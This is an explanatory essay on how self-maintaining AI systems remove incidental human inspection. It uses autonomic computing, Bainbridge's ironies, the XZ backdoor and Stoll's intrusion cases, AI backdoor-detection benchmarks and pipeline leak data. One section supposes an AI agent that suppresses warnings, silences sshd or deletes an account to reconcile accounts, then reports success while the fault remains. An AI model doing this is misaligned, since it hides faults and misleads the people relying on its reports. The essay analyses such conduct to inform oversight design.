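# Losing incidental human inspection when AI systems maintain and repair themselves

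## What incidental inspection is and how self-repair removes it

In incidental inspection, a person notices a fault or anomaly while doing work that has another purpose. It happens wherever people maintain machines and computer systems. In an ordinary case from Flying's *Crack Me Up*, a collection of aircraft fault reports, the operator of a twin-engined Piper asked for troubleshooting of low oil pressure on the right engine. The technician saw a film of oil on the case of the left engine, looked closer and found a 1.3-inch crack near one of the cylinders. Such finds are familiar in aviation, and NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *Aviation Maintenance Heroes* (2026) credits technicians with often revealing unusual or emerging hazards.

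AI systems now do a growing share of maintenance and repair. When a program restarts a failed server or rewrites faulty code, no technician opens the cabinet or reads the log, and whatever else the technician would have noticed is missed unless something else detects it. A company that automates a repair therefore also ends the incidental inspection that came with it, even if nobody decided to end it.

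Deliberate inspection is looking for faults on purpose, by schedule, sample or rule. British gas and electricity suppliers long had a licence duty to inspect every customer's meter at least once every two years. *British Gas's request for changes to its meter inspection licence obligations*, a document from the energy regulator Ofgem, lists what the supplier had to look for: deterioration that might make the meter unsafe or inaccurate, tampering, and theft. The visitor also read the meter, so many of these visits came to look unnecessary once smart meters sent readings automatically. Ofgem consulted the public twice in 2015 before it dropped the duty. Its *Decision on reforming suppliers' meter inspection obligations* gives the reason that other legal obligations would achieve the same aims more effectively. Because the duty was a written rule, Ofgem had to repeal it, and people had a chance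 to object. Incidental inspection usually appears in no licence, job description or budget, so its removal prompts no consultation.

A monitor is an automated check that raises an alert when a measured value or event meets a preset condition. An unforeseen fault is a kind of fault that nobody designed a monitor for. Reliability engineers use a related term, hidden failure, which Efficient Plant's *Understanding hidden failures in RCM analyses* (2003) explains as a failure that operating staff cannot see because the system as a whole keeps working. A fault is often both, but a hidden failure may have a monitor, and an unforeseen fault may be obvious to staff. Time to notice is the time between the start of a fault and the moment anyone or anything detects it. Detection is useful only if it leads to escalation, which means the observation reaches someone with the authority and duty to act on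 it.

### The self-repair loop

A self-maintaining system detects, diagnoses and repairs its own faults with little or no human work. The best-known version of the idea is "autonomic computing", which IBM's research director, Paul Horn, proposed in 2001. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. IBM worried that computer systems were becoming too large and interconnected for skilled staff to install, tune and repair.

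*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes the design, in which each component has a manager program that monitors it, analyses the data, plans a response and executes the plan, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. When a fault occurs, the system measures by collecting logs and readings, then diagnoses the fault by comparing those data with stored information about its own configuration. It can request extra monitors if the data are insufficient. It plans a repair by matching the diagnosis against known software patches, and alerts a human programmer if no patch fits. It acts by installing the patch and verifies the repair by testing again.

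Kephart and Chess illustrate this with an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program looks up which modules depend on which, reads the log files and infers which of the three caused the problem. It then writes a problem ticket and sends it to a software developer, who debugs the module.

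Under manual maintenance, a person carries out every step of this loop. They read the log, search through the system for the cause, make the change and look at the result. In the accounting example, the developer comes in only at the end, with a ticket about one module that a program has already identified. They have no reason to open the other four modules or to check the logs for anything else odd.

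IBM expected people to withdraw in stages. Ganek and Corbi's 2003 overview of the programme, *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, sets out five levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Produces data from many separate sources | Set up, monitor and replace each element |
| Managed | Gathers the data onto fewer consoles | Analyse the data and act |
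| Predictive | Correlates the data and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions |
| Adaptive | Correlates the data and acts | Manage performance against service agreements |
| Autonomic | Runs according to business policy | Attend to business needs and adjust the objectives |

As AI systems take over their own maintenance, people stop looking at them closely before they stop acting on them. At the predictive level, a person still approves each repair and is formally in charge of it, but bases that approval on a correlation the system made. An organisation could therefore keep human approval for every repair and still lose most of its incidental inspection.

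Later designs put AI in the middle of the loop. Gill, Xu and colleagues (2022) use it for the analysis and planning steps, add a check that the plan will work before the system carries it out, and list needing fewer people to maintain the system among the benefits. The 2003 design called a programmer when no known patch fitted the diagnosis. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools to finish a task, removes that occasion for human inspection too if it can write a new patch.

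Some loops never reach the cause of a fault. *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (Mousavi, Azizi Babani and Flammini, 2020) distinguishes self-healing, which brings a running program back to normal service, from self-repair, which finds the faulty code and changes it. After self-healing, the program may run well and still contain the fault, and the process does not always include the verification step. Similarly, Kephart and Chess wrote that a component with a failing supplier may skip the diagnosis and find a new supplier. These are masking repairs, which remove the symptom, and sometimes the evidence, but leave the cause. People also make masking repairs when they restart a machine, but someone who restarts the same machine every week will probably start to wonder what is causing the problem.

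### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic argument about how automation affects the people who remain, predates IBM's programme by two decades. It is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can specify and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks are hard: watching for rare abnormalities, diagnosing them, and taking over when the automatic control fails.

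Automation also removes the practice that those tasks require. Physical control skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been watching the plant may handle it like a beginner when something is already wrong. Operators also lose general knowledge of how the process behaves if they don't use it, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

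Knowledge of the plant's current state bears most closely on incidental inspection. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. That feel lets an operator recognise a reading as odd, whereas an operator who arrives in response to an alarm has to work out the plant's state under pressure from whatever the displays show.

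Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens, so telling operators to watch more carefully does not help. Making them keep a written log fails as well, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The controller holds the reading steady while the fault grows, and the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.

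Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her argument to training, procedures and design, where a remedy can also enlarge the problem. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series by a software practitioner, applies it to office work that AI agents perform while a human operator monitors them.

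### Three separate losses

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with the loss of skill. Replacing a human maintainer with a self-maintaining system causes two other losses, and a remedy for one of the three may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious loss is that people observe the system less often. Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, followed database and web administrators at large American service centres and collected nearly 200 hours of videotape. In three troubleshooting episodes, administrators spent about a quarter of the time on tools, infrastructure and people not directly related to the problem. One administrator who wanted to correct a web server's settings first had to find out who controlled access to the machine and persuade her to grant it. These detours are inefficient, but they are also how administrators come to see parts of the system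 that nobody has complained about. The study measured the time spent on detours and not what administrators discovered during them, so it is evidence of their exposure to other parts of the system but tells us little about how much they found there.

Weaker skill is a separate problem because it reduces what a person learns from each inspection. Haubert, in *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System*, illustrated this with data backup. An administrator who does it by hand starts a log, runs the copy command, reads the log to check that the copy succeeded, and stores the tape. The work is tedious and people often get it wrong, but it teaches the administrator what normal messages look like, so deviations stand out even without an explicit error. A script that only types the commands preserves this knowledge, while one that also checks the log begins to erode it. If the backup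 runs on a timer and reports only errors, the administrator has no regular contact with the process. Haubert reasoned from general research on human performance and did not measure administrators, but the progression is plausible. It suggests that automating the reading erodes skill more than automating the typing does.

Self-repair also removes an independent witness to the repair. Ganek and Corbi described an application server that freezes for several seconds at a time. The system compares live data with records of past problems, infers that certain memory settings are too low, resets them without interrupting service, and sends the administrator a report of what it did. If the inference was wrong, the report will probably be wrong in the same way. Haubert listed backup errors of this type, in which the tape records no data or the account running the job lacks permission to copy some of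 the files, but the script still finishes "correctly". The mistake surfaces when somebody needs the backup. In *Dealing with Ghosts*, Russell, Maglio and colleagues (2003) argued that people must be able to understand, review and reverse automatic actions, which depends heavily on how well the system can explain itself. An explanation makes review easier, but it comes from the system under review, so a witness also needs some access to the machine that does not go through that system.

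### A simple model of time to notice

The effect of removing visits depends heavily on what else is watching. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that people make *v* routine visits a week to a piece of equipment, that each visit has a chance *p* of revealing a certain fault, and that a monitor detects this kind of fault at an average rate of *m* times a week. If the chances are independent and stay constant, visits find the fault at a rate of *vp* a week, the two rates add, and the average wait for the first detection is the reciprocal of their sum:

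mean time to notice = 1 / (*vp* + *m*)

Take five visits a week and a 2% chance on each, so that *vp* is 0.1.

| Monitor's detection rate (*m*) | With visits | Without visits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a week | 0.99 days | 1 day |
| 0.1 a week | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 0 (unforeseen fault) | 10 weeks | Only when it does damage |

Ending the visits delays detection by about twenty minutes if a good monitor exists. If there is no monitor, it removes the only protection, an inspector who misses the fault 98 times in 100. Suppose the fault, left alone, does damage after twenty weeks on average, a rate of 0.05 a week. The visits find it at a rate of 0.1 a week, so they catch it before the damage in 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds, of cases, compared with none if the visits end.

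The three losses affect different parts of the formula. Fewer observations lower *v*. Weaker skill lowers *p*. If only one visit a week remains and the visitor has a 0.5% chance of noticing the fault, the average wait is 200 weeks. The lack of a witness matters for faults that the repair itself introduces or conceals, because *m* may be zero for those faults even when a monitor reports no problem.

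The assumption of independence overstates how likely the visits are to catch a fault. Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables their task makes them look at, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in the rest. If the work never takes a technician past a certain pipe, *p* for that pipe is zero, and even five visits a week won't catch a fault there.

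### The case for the machines

An engineer who designs monitors could accept this arithmetic and still want to eliminate the visits, because machines can check every component continuously without tiring. Bainbridge conceded that once a decision can be fully specified, a computer makes it faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more accurate criteria. In Manitoba Hydro's *Advanced mobile leak detection increases customer safety* (2023), an employee of the Canadian utility describes a gas leak so small that surveyors on foot struggled to find it, while a laser sensor on a vehicle detected it on every pass at the posted speed limit. This was only one leak in a demonstration, but the surveyors were looking for leaks, and people who were there to do something else would presumably have done worse.

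People also pay less attention to systems in practice than the argument for incidental inspection tends to imply. Barrett and colleagues rarely saw administrators checking the health of their systems from a console; the administrators mostly reacted to failures. The researchers also retell the story of an operator who reformatted a backup disk believing that a second backup existed, but the second had failed long before and nobody had repaired it. Citizens Advice (2015), the statutory consumer representative, wanted to keep the two-yearly inspection of traditional meters. But it agreed that routine visits uncovered only a relatively small share of energy theft, and it expected smart meters to make some kinds easier to detect.

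A visit that might reveal a fault can also cause one, and the formula above leaves this out. Ganek and Corbi attributed about 40% of computer outages to operator error, which they blamed on complexity and time pressure, not poor training.

The usual argument that a monitor detects only what its designer anticipated is weaker than it was in 1983. Gill and colleagues describe AI systems that flag abnormal patterns in network traffic, which does not require a separate rule for each fault, and an AI agent that reads a whole log to fix one problem could in principle notice another. But these systems are limited to the data they receive. A film of oil on an engine case goes unrecorded unless someone has pointed a camera at the engine, and an agent that notices something odd still needs an instruction to report it and a person to receive the report.

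Suppose that out of 100 faults, automation cuts the time to notice from ten weeks to one day for 95, while the other five are found only through the damage they do. By any average of detection speed, this is a great improvement. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious the other five faults are. If they are minor, the engineer is right and the visits were not worth their cost. If one of them is an intruder or a cracked engine, the most important fault is missing from the improvement that the average shows.

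Operators could collect most of the facts needed to settle this for a given system. They would need to record how each fault was found, what the person who found it was doing at the time, and what the fault cost or would have cost. They would also need a count of the faults that visits cause, a record of whether the money saved on visits went into better monitors, and an estimate of *p*, which they can get by planting harmless faults and counting how many of them people report. A before-and-after comparison would be most useful, and Britain came close to having one for its meters. Ofgem had let British Gas inspect most of its meters every five years instead of every two, on condition that it sent in quarterly reports with safety indicators. Citizens Advice asked Ofgem to publish an analysis of those data, because the consultation on ending the inspection duty for every supplier had included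 none of them.

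## The XZ backdoor and the 75-cent accounting error: intrusions found during other work

Few intrusions leave a good record of how somebody found them and what that person was doing at the time, but two do. In 2024, a man who was timing a database found a backdoor in the XZ compression library. A backdoor is hidden code that lets in anyone who knows the secret way to trigger it. In 1986, a man who was trying to balance a computer's accounts found a break-in at a Californian research laboratory.

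### From a noisy benchmark to a backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the open-source database PostgreSQL, was reviewing a new feature and measuring how much it slowed the database in one unusual case. The difference was so small that he needed a machine with nothing else running. But sshd, a program that accepts remote logins on Linux servers, kept using the processor in short bursts. Automated scanners were trying to log in from the internet with wrong usernames, and refusing them should have taken almost no processor time.

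Freund described how he found the backdoor on the Linux news site LWN, in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024). He ran a profiler, a tool that shows which parts of a program use the processor's time. It traced much of the time to liblzma, XZ's library, but could not identify the function responsible. He then remembered an odd warning from Valgrind, a program that checks for memory errors, during his automated tests of PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier. In an interview for The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he said that he saw the processor use first and measured the login delay later, to help find the cause. This corrected a popular version of the story, in which he first noticed that his logins took half a second too long.

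The message that made the discovery public on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds after. When Freund started sshd by hand to study it, the slowdown disappeared, because the backdoor stayed inactive if it found signs of a terminal or a debugger. He worked out which settings kept it active, and then he could measure the slowdown without logging in. Asking sshd for its help text took about half a second with the backdoor active and a hundredth of a second without. This gave him a quick test, and he could record the sequence of code the processor ran in both states and look for the point where the two sequences diverged.

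He still had innocent explanations for much of what he saw. He recalled on the podcast that he realized something was badly wrong when he watched the library being built. The build compiled the same file several times with different results, and one version was about 50 kilobytes larger than before. Even then he blamed Debian, the Linux distribution he was using, because a copy built from XZ's public code repository was clean. But the official release archives contained a line that the repository lacked. During packaging, that line started a disguised script, which extracted the backdoor from files that looked like test data.

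The sshd program does not use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts and supervises services, and systemd's library loads liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor redirected the function that checks a user's cryptographic key, so its code ran before the user had proved who they were. Freund thought it would probably allow unauthorised access or let an outsider run commands.

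### The coincidences

Freund himself stressed how lucky the discovery was. It depended on at least these circumstances:

- He was running Debian's unstable version. The backdoored releases had reached few distributions, and mostly their pre-release versions.
- His benchmark needed an idle machine. He said that an open web browser would have used enough processor time to hide the bursts.
- He had switched off the processor's automatic speed boost to get steadier results, which made each burst last longer.
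- Scanners happened to be trying to log in, and every attempt ran the slow code.
- The Valgrind complaint had already made him suspicious.
- The backdoor was slow. Freund suspected that the attackers had rushed it, because developers were discussing a change that would have cut the link between sshd and liblzma.

An automated Valgrind test raised the alarm around 27 February, within days of the first backdoored release, which complicates the usual account of a curious person seeing what the machines missed. Freund looked into the warning but could not get through the disguised build scripts in the time he had, so he made a masking repair by hand, suppressing the warning in the hope that a new version would fix the problem. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he was not sure he would have found the backdoor in March if he had not remembered the earlier failure.

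The last circumstance was also partly the result of deliberate security work. The developers who wanted to cut the link had no particular threat in mind, but they were trying to reduce the amount of code that an attacker could reach through sshd. If Freund is right that the attackers were rushing, the developers' work helped produce the symptom he stumbled on.

### Seventy-five cents at Berkeley

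Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had just begun managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. On his second day, according to Sifton's *Hunt the hacker*, he was asked to find out why the previous month's books did not balance. The gap was 75 cents. Stoll said in a television interview, C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), that such a small sum deserved attention because an error of thousands of dollars usually has a simple cause, while one of 75 cents is a real puzzle.

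*Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll's own article in *Communications of the ACM* (1988), traces the error to an account that somebody had created without a billing address, which left the laboratory's accounting program unable to balance its books. Staff deleted the account, but the problem continued, and they then found someone with a system manager's powers trying to alter the accounting records. Meanwhile, the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that somebody at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers.

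The laboratory let the intruder stay and watched him. When Stoll first called the FBI, the agent asked how much money he had lost and, on hearing it was 75 cents, told him to go away. Over ten months the intruder attacked about 450 computers, mostly at military and defence sites, and entered more than 30. The trail led to Germany.

Stoll was deliberately inspecting the accounts and Freund was deliberately hunting for sources of noise, but both found the intrusions incidentally. They had a reason to care about a discrepancy that most people would have ignored, and both knew what normal looked like. Freund knew roughly how much CPU time a failed login should take and that a profiler should be able to identify the function it is timing. They were also free to follow the problem outside their own work. Freund belonged to neither the XZ project nor the sshd project, and Stoll wrote that his group,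 which had no funding for a long investigation, was constantly tempted to drop it.

No monitor at either site was designed to detect the intrusion that had occurred. The accounting program checked sums, and Valgrind checked memory use. Each produced a correct alert about a symptom, but a person had to work out that an intruder had caused it.

### What an automated maintainer would have done

Suppose an AI agent had been given Freund's task and told to produce a clean benchmark. The following reasoning is untested. The quickest way to reduce background activity on the machine is to stop sshd or block the scanners. The agent could also repeat the benchmark many times and discard the runs that coincided with a burst of sshd activity. Any of these would give the right figure for the database and leave the backdoor in place. An agent told to reconcile Stoll's accounts could delete the user account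 that had no billing address, write off the 75 cents and report success.

People took the same shortcuts. Freund suppressed a warning, and the Berkeley staff deleted the account. But they were still there when the trouble returned, and they connected it with what they had seen before. An agent that begins each task with no record of earlier ones would treat the Valgrind error and the processor bursts as unrelated problems.

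An agent might also have done better than Freund, who gave up in February because he was short of time. Because an agent's time costs little, it could have spent that night tracing the memory error through the build scripts and found the backdoor a month earlier. I expect the wording of the task to matter a good deal. An agent can succeed by suppressing the warning if its task is to make the tests pass, but requiring it to explain each warning before silencing it gives the same model a reason to keep investigating.

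An AI agent would also need to know whom to tell. Bug reports normally go to a project's maintainers, but in this case a maintainer was either the attacker or someone whose computer an attacker controlled. Freund therefore wrote to Debian's security team, and later to a mailing list for Linux distributions, instead of reporting the problem to XZ. An agent that always reported faults to the project concerned would have warned the attacker.

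Researchers could test much of this by giving agents an ordinary maintenance job on a machine with a newly planted backdoor. The XZ backdoor would be a poor choice because it is probably described in current models' training data.

### Survivors' stories

Both stories are famous because they ended in a discovery. Nobody records the times an engineer noticed an odd burst of processor use and ignored it, so the two cases show that incidental inspection can catch an intruder but not how often it does. Thomas Roccia, the security researcher who appeared with Freund on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, asked how many such backdoors had gone undetected.

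Many people had contact with the XZ attacker or with the backdoor's symptoms without discovering the backdoor. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for about two years before releasing it. The release caused memory errors and crashes on some systems, and Jia Tan discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. A reply to Freund's announcement on Mastodon quoted someone whom Jia Tan had pressed for weeks to get the new version into Fedora, another distribution. In the time-to-notice model, the number of visits was high and the chance of discovery on each one was tiny.

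Stoll's case also provides a rarer kind of evidence, a count of how many sites failed to detect or report an intruder. His group recorded the intruder's keystrokes, so they knew which computers he had tried to enter. Only five sites, which Stoll put at 1 to 2%, got in touch after detecting an attempt. Some others may have noticed and said nothing, since several military sites had detected intruders arriving by telephone line and not bothered to trace them. The figure therefore shows that operators rarely both noticed an attempt and reported it, but not how many noticed. The telephone records also showed that the attacks had begun many months before anybody at Berkeley looked into the 75 cents.

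A fair count would also include the time spent on false trails. For every discovery like Freund's, there are presumably many cases where an engineer spent an evening on an oddity that turned out to be a misconfigured package, and those also make poor stories.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes several other backdoors in open-source software, including one in the PHP programming language in 2021, and attributes their discovery to luck and manual review. If the organised defences were missing these backdoors, even an unreliable human check helped. But that is a weak argument for keeping people in maintenance if machines can now search the same code deliberately.

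### What machines find when they look

AI can already search for software flaws on a scale that people cannot match. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 45 AI agents their own machines, a shared forum and the goal of finding vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. Agents working together found many flaws that agents with separate assignments had missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little. Most such flaws are presumably honest mistakes rather than backdoors, but any that had been there for years are evidence of the limits of incidental inspection, because nobody who worked on that code in the meantime had reported them.

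Backdoors are harder, because somebody has tried to make them look normal. For the BinaryAudit benchmark, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, planted backdoors in open-source network programs and gave AI agents only the compiled files, without the source code. The agents had standard tools for taking such files apart. The backdoors were fairly obvious ones that a skilled human specialist could have found without much trouble. Results on the benchmark's site, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, include these:

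| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (highest effort) | 46% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 also found 49%. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the zero false-alarm rate is based on few clean files. Across all the models in the original test, the false-alarm rate was 28%. The best result rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

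One failure resembles the problem with an automated maintainer. Grabowski and colleagues had added code to a network program that ran any command it received in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and the instruction that ran the command. Freund had tested the innocent explanations he thought of, but Claude concluded that the code was probably the program's normal way of running scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from.

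*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 AI models could investigate break-ins and plan repairs. The models received disk copies from ten cloud computers that had been attacked for the study, along with alerts from a commercial security product. They reliably found problems that the alerts pointed to, but were much weaker at searching the disks for intrusions that had raised no alert. On average, they detected 75.4% of the graded items on the intrusion itself, but 58.8% of those on the mechanisms an intruder leaves behind to get back in. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% for detection and repair planning combined, and no model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone. In a self-maintaining system, such a fix would be a masking repair that left the intruder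 a way back in.

Conventional automation has done better than these models on a narrower task. Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that uses fuzzing instead of an AI model. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. To establish what is normal, Lily records which kinds of request each run makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version of the program and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

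In one example, a file-transfer program gave full control of the computer to anyone who entered a username containing a smiley. Lily reduced 1,407 changed lines of code to seven for a person to read. Over repeated ten-minute trials on 13 programs, it caught 90% of backdoors in individual code changes, with false alarms on 0.2% of harmless changes. For complete releases, it caught 83% of backdoors, with a false alarm rate of 4.3%.

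The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are rare. If one code change in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 20 false alarms for each backdoor present, and a maintainer could clear each alarm by reading a few lines. If backdoors were equally rare in compiled files, a tool with a 28% false-alarm rate would raise about 2,800 false alarms for each one, and people would soon stop reading them.

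Lily was not tested on XZ and may well have missed that backdoor, which used a cryptographic check that random inputs are very unlikely to pass. The attackers had also disabled the project's fuzzing. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest running this kind of testing as a separate service on the platform that hosts the code, where a project's maintainers cannot switch it off. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, instead look at the people around the code, using language models to assess 66 important Debian packages for warning signs such as irregular promotions of contributors and too little review. Jia Tan rose with the help of other accounts that pressed the original maintainer to hand over control, and this kind of assessment might flag such a history before any backdoor exists.

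All these systems had been told to look for problems, so their scores measure deliberate inspection. For known kinds of backdoor, using the best system is already far more reliable than waiting for an engineer to find one by chance. The scores do not show whether an agent working on a benchmark or a set of accounts would notice an intruder, or would mention it if it did.

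## Pipeline leaks: who or what notices first

American pipeline operators have to tell their regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), how they first learned of each serious accident. The form's options include instruments, control-room staff, workers on site, patrols and the public. These reports make it possible to count who or what notices leaks, although the count leaves out leaks that nobody has found.

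Controllers run a long pipeline from a distant room, using a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to read pressures and flow rates and to operate the pumps and valves. SCADA is mainly for running the pipeline, but a sudden drop in pressure can also reveal a rupture. Many operators of oil and fuel pipelines add software, called computational pipeline monitoring, that checks the same readings for signs of a leak.

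### How the software detects a leak

The simplest version is a balance of volumes:

1. Meters measure how much liquid enters and leaves the line over a set period, such as an hour.
2. The software estimates how much the volume stored in the line has changed. A pipe holds slightly more liquid when the pressure rises.
3. It subtracts the outflow and the increase in storage from the inflow.
4. It compares the result with a threshold and raises an alarm if the result is larger.

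unexplained loss = flow in − flow out − increase in stored volume

Suppose 10,000 barrels enter a line in an hour, 9,880 leave, and the stored volume rises by 30. The unexplained loss is 90 barrels. If the threshold is 1% of the flow, or 100 barrels an hour, the software raises no alarm. A leak just below the threshold could release almost 2,400 barrels (about 100,000 gallons) a day until someone noticed it.

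The operator cannot simply lower the threshold, because a threshold below the normal error would cause false alarms on a sound pipe. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) explain in *Leak Detection Study* that meter errors and uncertainty about the volume in the line limit the method. Both are a percentage of the flow, so a pipeline with a higher flow can lose more oil without an alarm.

Averaging over a longer period lets the software detect smaller leaks. If the hourly errors are random and independent, averaging over 24 hours shrinks them by a factor of about five, and the threshold in the example could fall to about 20 barrels an hour. The software would then take up to a day to detect a leak of that size. Averaging also doesn't correct for a meter that always reads slightly high. An operator can run a fast test for ruptures alongside a slow one for smaller leaks.

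Some leaks are far below either threshold. European operators reported nine thefts or attempted thefts from their pipelines in 2024 (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines*). Half of the illegal taps with a known flow took less than a cubic metre an hour, which would be about 0.06% of the flow in the example. Of the eight cases where operators said how they detected the tampering, routine surveillance found four and an automatic system found one. These numbers are too small to establish a rate, but they are consistent with the arithmetic in the example.

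### The American count

Shaw and colleagues worked for the engineering firm Kiefner & Associates, which PHMSA had hired to study leak detection. They used accident reports from 1 January 2010 to 7 July 2012. Their main sample for liquid pipelines was 197 releases along the right-of-way, the strip of land that a pipeline crosses. The reports on 32 of these, all small, omit who or what noticed the release first. The table covers the other 165 and separately shows the 28 largest releases from the pipe wall or its seam, all above the 29,230-gallon average for such releases.

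| First to identify the release | All with an answer (165) | Large releases (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments (SCADA or leak software) | 23 (14%) | 11 (39%) |
| Control-room staff | 10 (6%) | 2 (7%) |
| Workers on site, including contractors | 38 (23%) | 5 (18%) |
| Air or ground patrol | 14 (8%) | 2 (7%) |
| Public | 45 (27%) | 3 (11%) |
| Emergency responders | 14 (8%) | 5 (18%) |
| Whoever caused the damage | 11 (7%) | 0 |
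| Pressure test or other | 10 (6%) | 0 |

Instruments were the third most common first detector of leaks overall, behind the public and workers on site, but they were most often the first to notice large releases. Of the 137 leaks left in the first column after removing the 28 large releases, instruments noticed only 12 (9%) first, compared with 39% of the large releases. That gap is too wide to be chance, and the balance method would explain it, since measurement error can hide a small leak but not a rupture.

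The instruments did poorly partly because equipment was missing. Leak software was working in only 86 of the 197 cases, but it helped to detect the release in only 17 of those, or 20%. SCADA was working in 152 cases and helped in 43, or 28%. These figures include more detections by the instruments than the table does, because they also cover releases that somebody else noticed first.

SCADA detected 19 of the 28 large releases, but instruments and control-room staff together were first to identify only 13. In at least six cases, therefore, SCADA showed signs of the leak but someone outside the control room identified it first. Better sensors would not have fixed another problem that Shaw and colleagues observed. In several of the larger spills, procedures may have let controllers ignore alarms, restart pumps or open a valve, which made the spill bigger.

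### What the reporting rules leave out

Instruments appear to do even worse on gas pipelines. On long-distance lines, SCADA was first to detect 21 of 141 releases, workers on site 40 and the public 38. On the local networks that supply homes and businesses, instruments were first to detect one of 276 accidents, and emergency responders 157.

The gas records leave out the most successful incidental inspections, those that found a leak before it did harm, so we can't conclude from them that firefighters are the best gas detectors. During the study period, operators generally had to report a gas release only if it killed someone or put them in hospital, caused at least $50,000 of damage, or lost at least three million cubic feet of gas. If a technician who had come to replace a meter smelled gas and fixed the leak that afternoon, there would usually be no report. The problem is smaller for liquids,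 because operators had to report spills of as little as five gallons.

Hutson makes a similar point in *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, an analysis of 1,976 accidents on gas transmission and gathering lines from 2010 to 2024. An accident appears in the data only if somebody detects it and it is serious enough to report. Methods of discovery differ with the cause of the failure and the type of system, and a comparison between two operators can reverse after accounting for how each finds its leaks. An operator may have more recorded accidents because it is better at noticing them. The sample may soon change again, since PHMSA (2026) has proposed a new definition of the property damage that makes an accident reportable.

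### The newest count

The most recent count of leaks by method of discovery is a European one that Cech and colleagues compiled for Concawe, the oil industry's research body, which has collected spill data since 1971. Its latest survey covers 60 operators with about 32,000 km of pipeline, and generally counts spills of at least one cubic metre (264 gallons). Outsiders were first to detect 51% of leaks from underground pipe, although some of them had caused the leak, for example by hitting the pipe with a digger. Automatic systems played a part in detecting 15% over the whole period and 24% in the last ten years.

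The ten-year average rose to almost 30% by 2016 and has since fallen to about 20%. Cech and colleagues attribute the fall to smaller leaks, which are harder for instruments to detect. This is plausible because accidental damage by outsiders, which tends to cause large spills, caused 21 spills in 2005–2014 but only five in 2015–2024. However, thieves caused 183 spills in the last ten reporting years, far more than all other causes together. If the discovery figures include theft, the recent average covers a different mix of leaks from the earlier one, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

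### Counting leaks and weighing them

A regulator who cares more about pollution than the number of leaks might rank each means of detection by the gallons spilled in the leaks it caught. In the American sample, the 28 large releases accounted for about 90% of the liquid that escaped from pipe walls and seams, so instruments would move to first place.

However, the volume spilled is a misleading measure of a detector's value because it depends on how long the leak lasted. Suppose a rupture releases 1,000 barrels an hour and sets off an alarm after six minutes, when 100 barrels have escaped. Elsewhere, a pipe seeps one barrel an hour for about six weeks, losing 1,000 barrels before a walker notices. If credit were based on spill size, the walker would get ten times as much as the alarm, but each hour of delay at the rupture would have released another 1,000 barrels. The right measure is the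 harm that early detection prevented, and estimating it requires judging when someone or something else would have noticed the leak.

A single accident can also skew a total by volume. The largest American release in the period, 843,444 gallons of crude oil from an Enbridge pipeline, accounts for more than a fifth of all the liquid lost from pipe walls and seams. SCADA was working but did not detect it, and the leak software was not working. A ranking by volume would depend heavily on this accident, although it is only one of the 197 failures counted.

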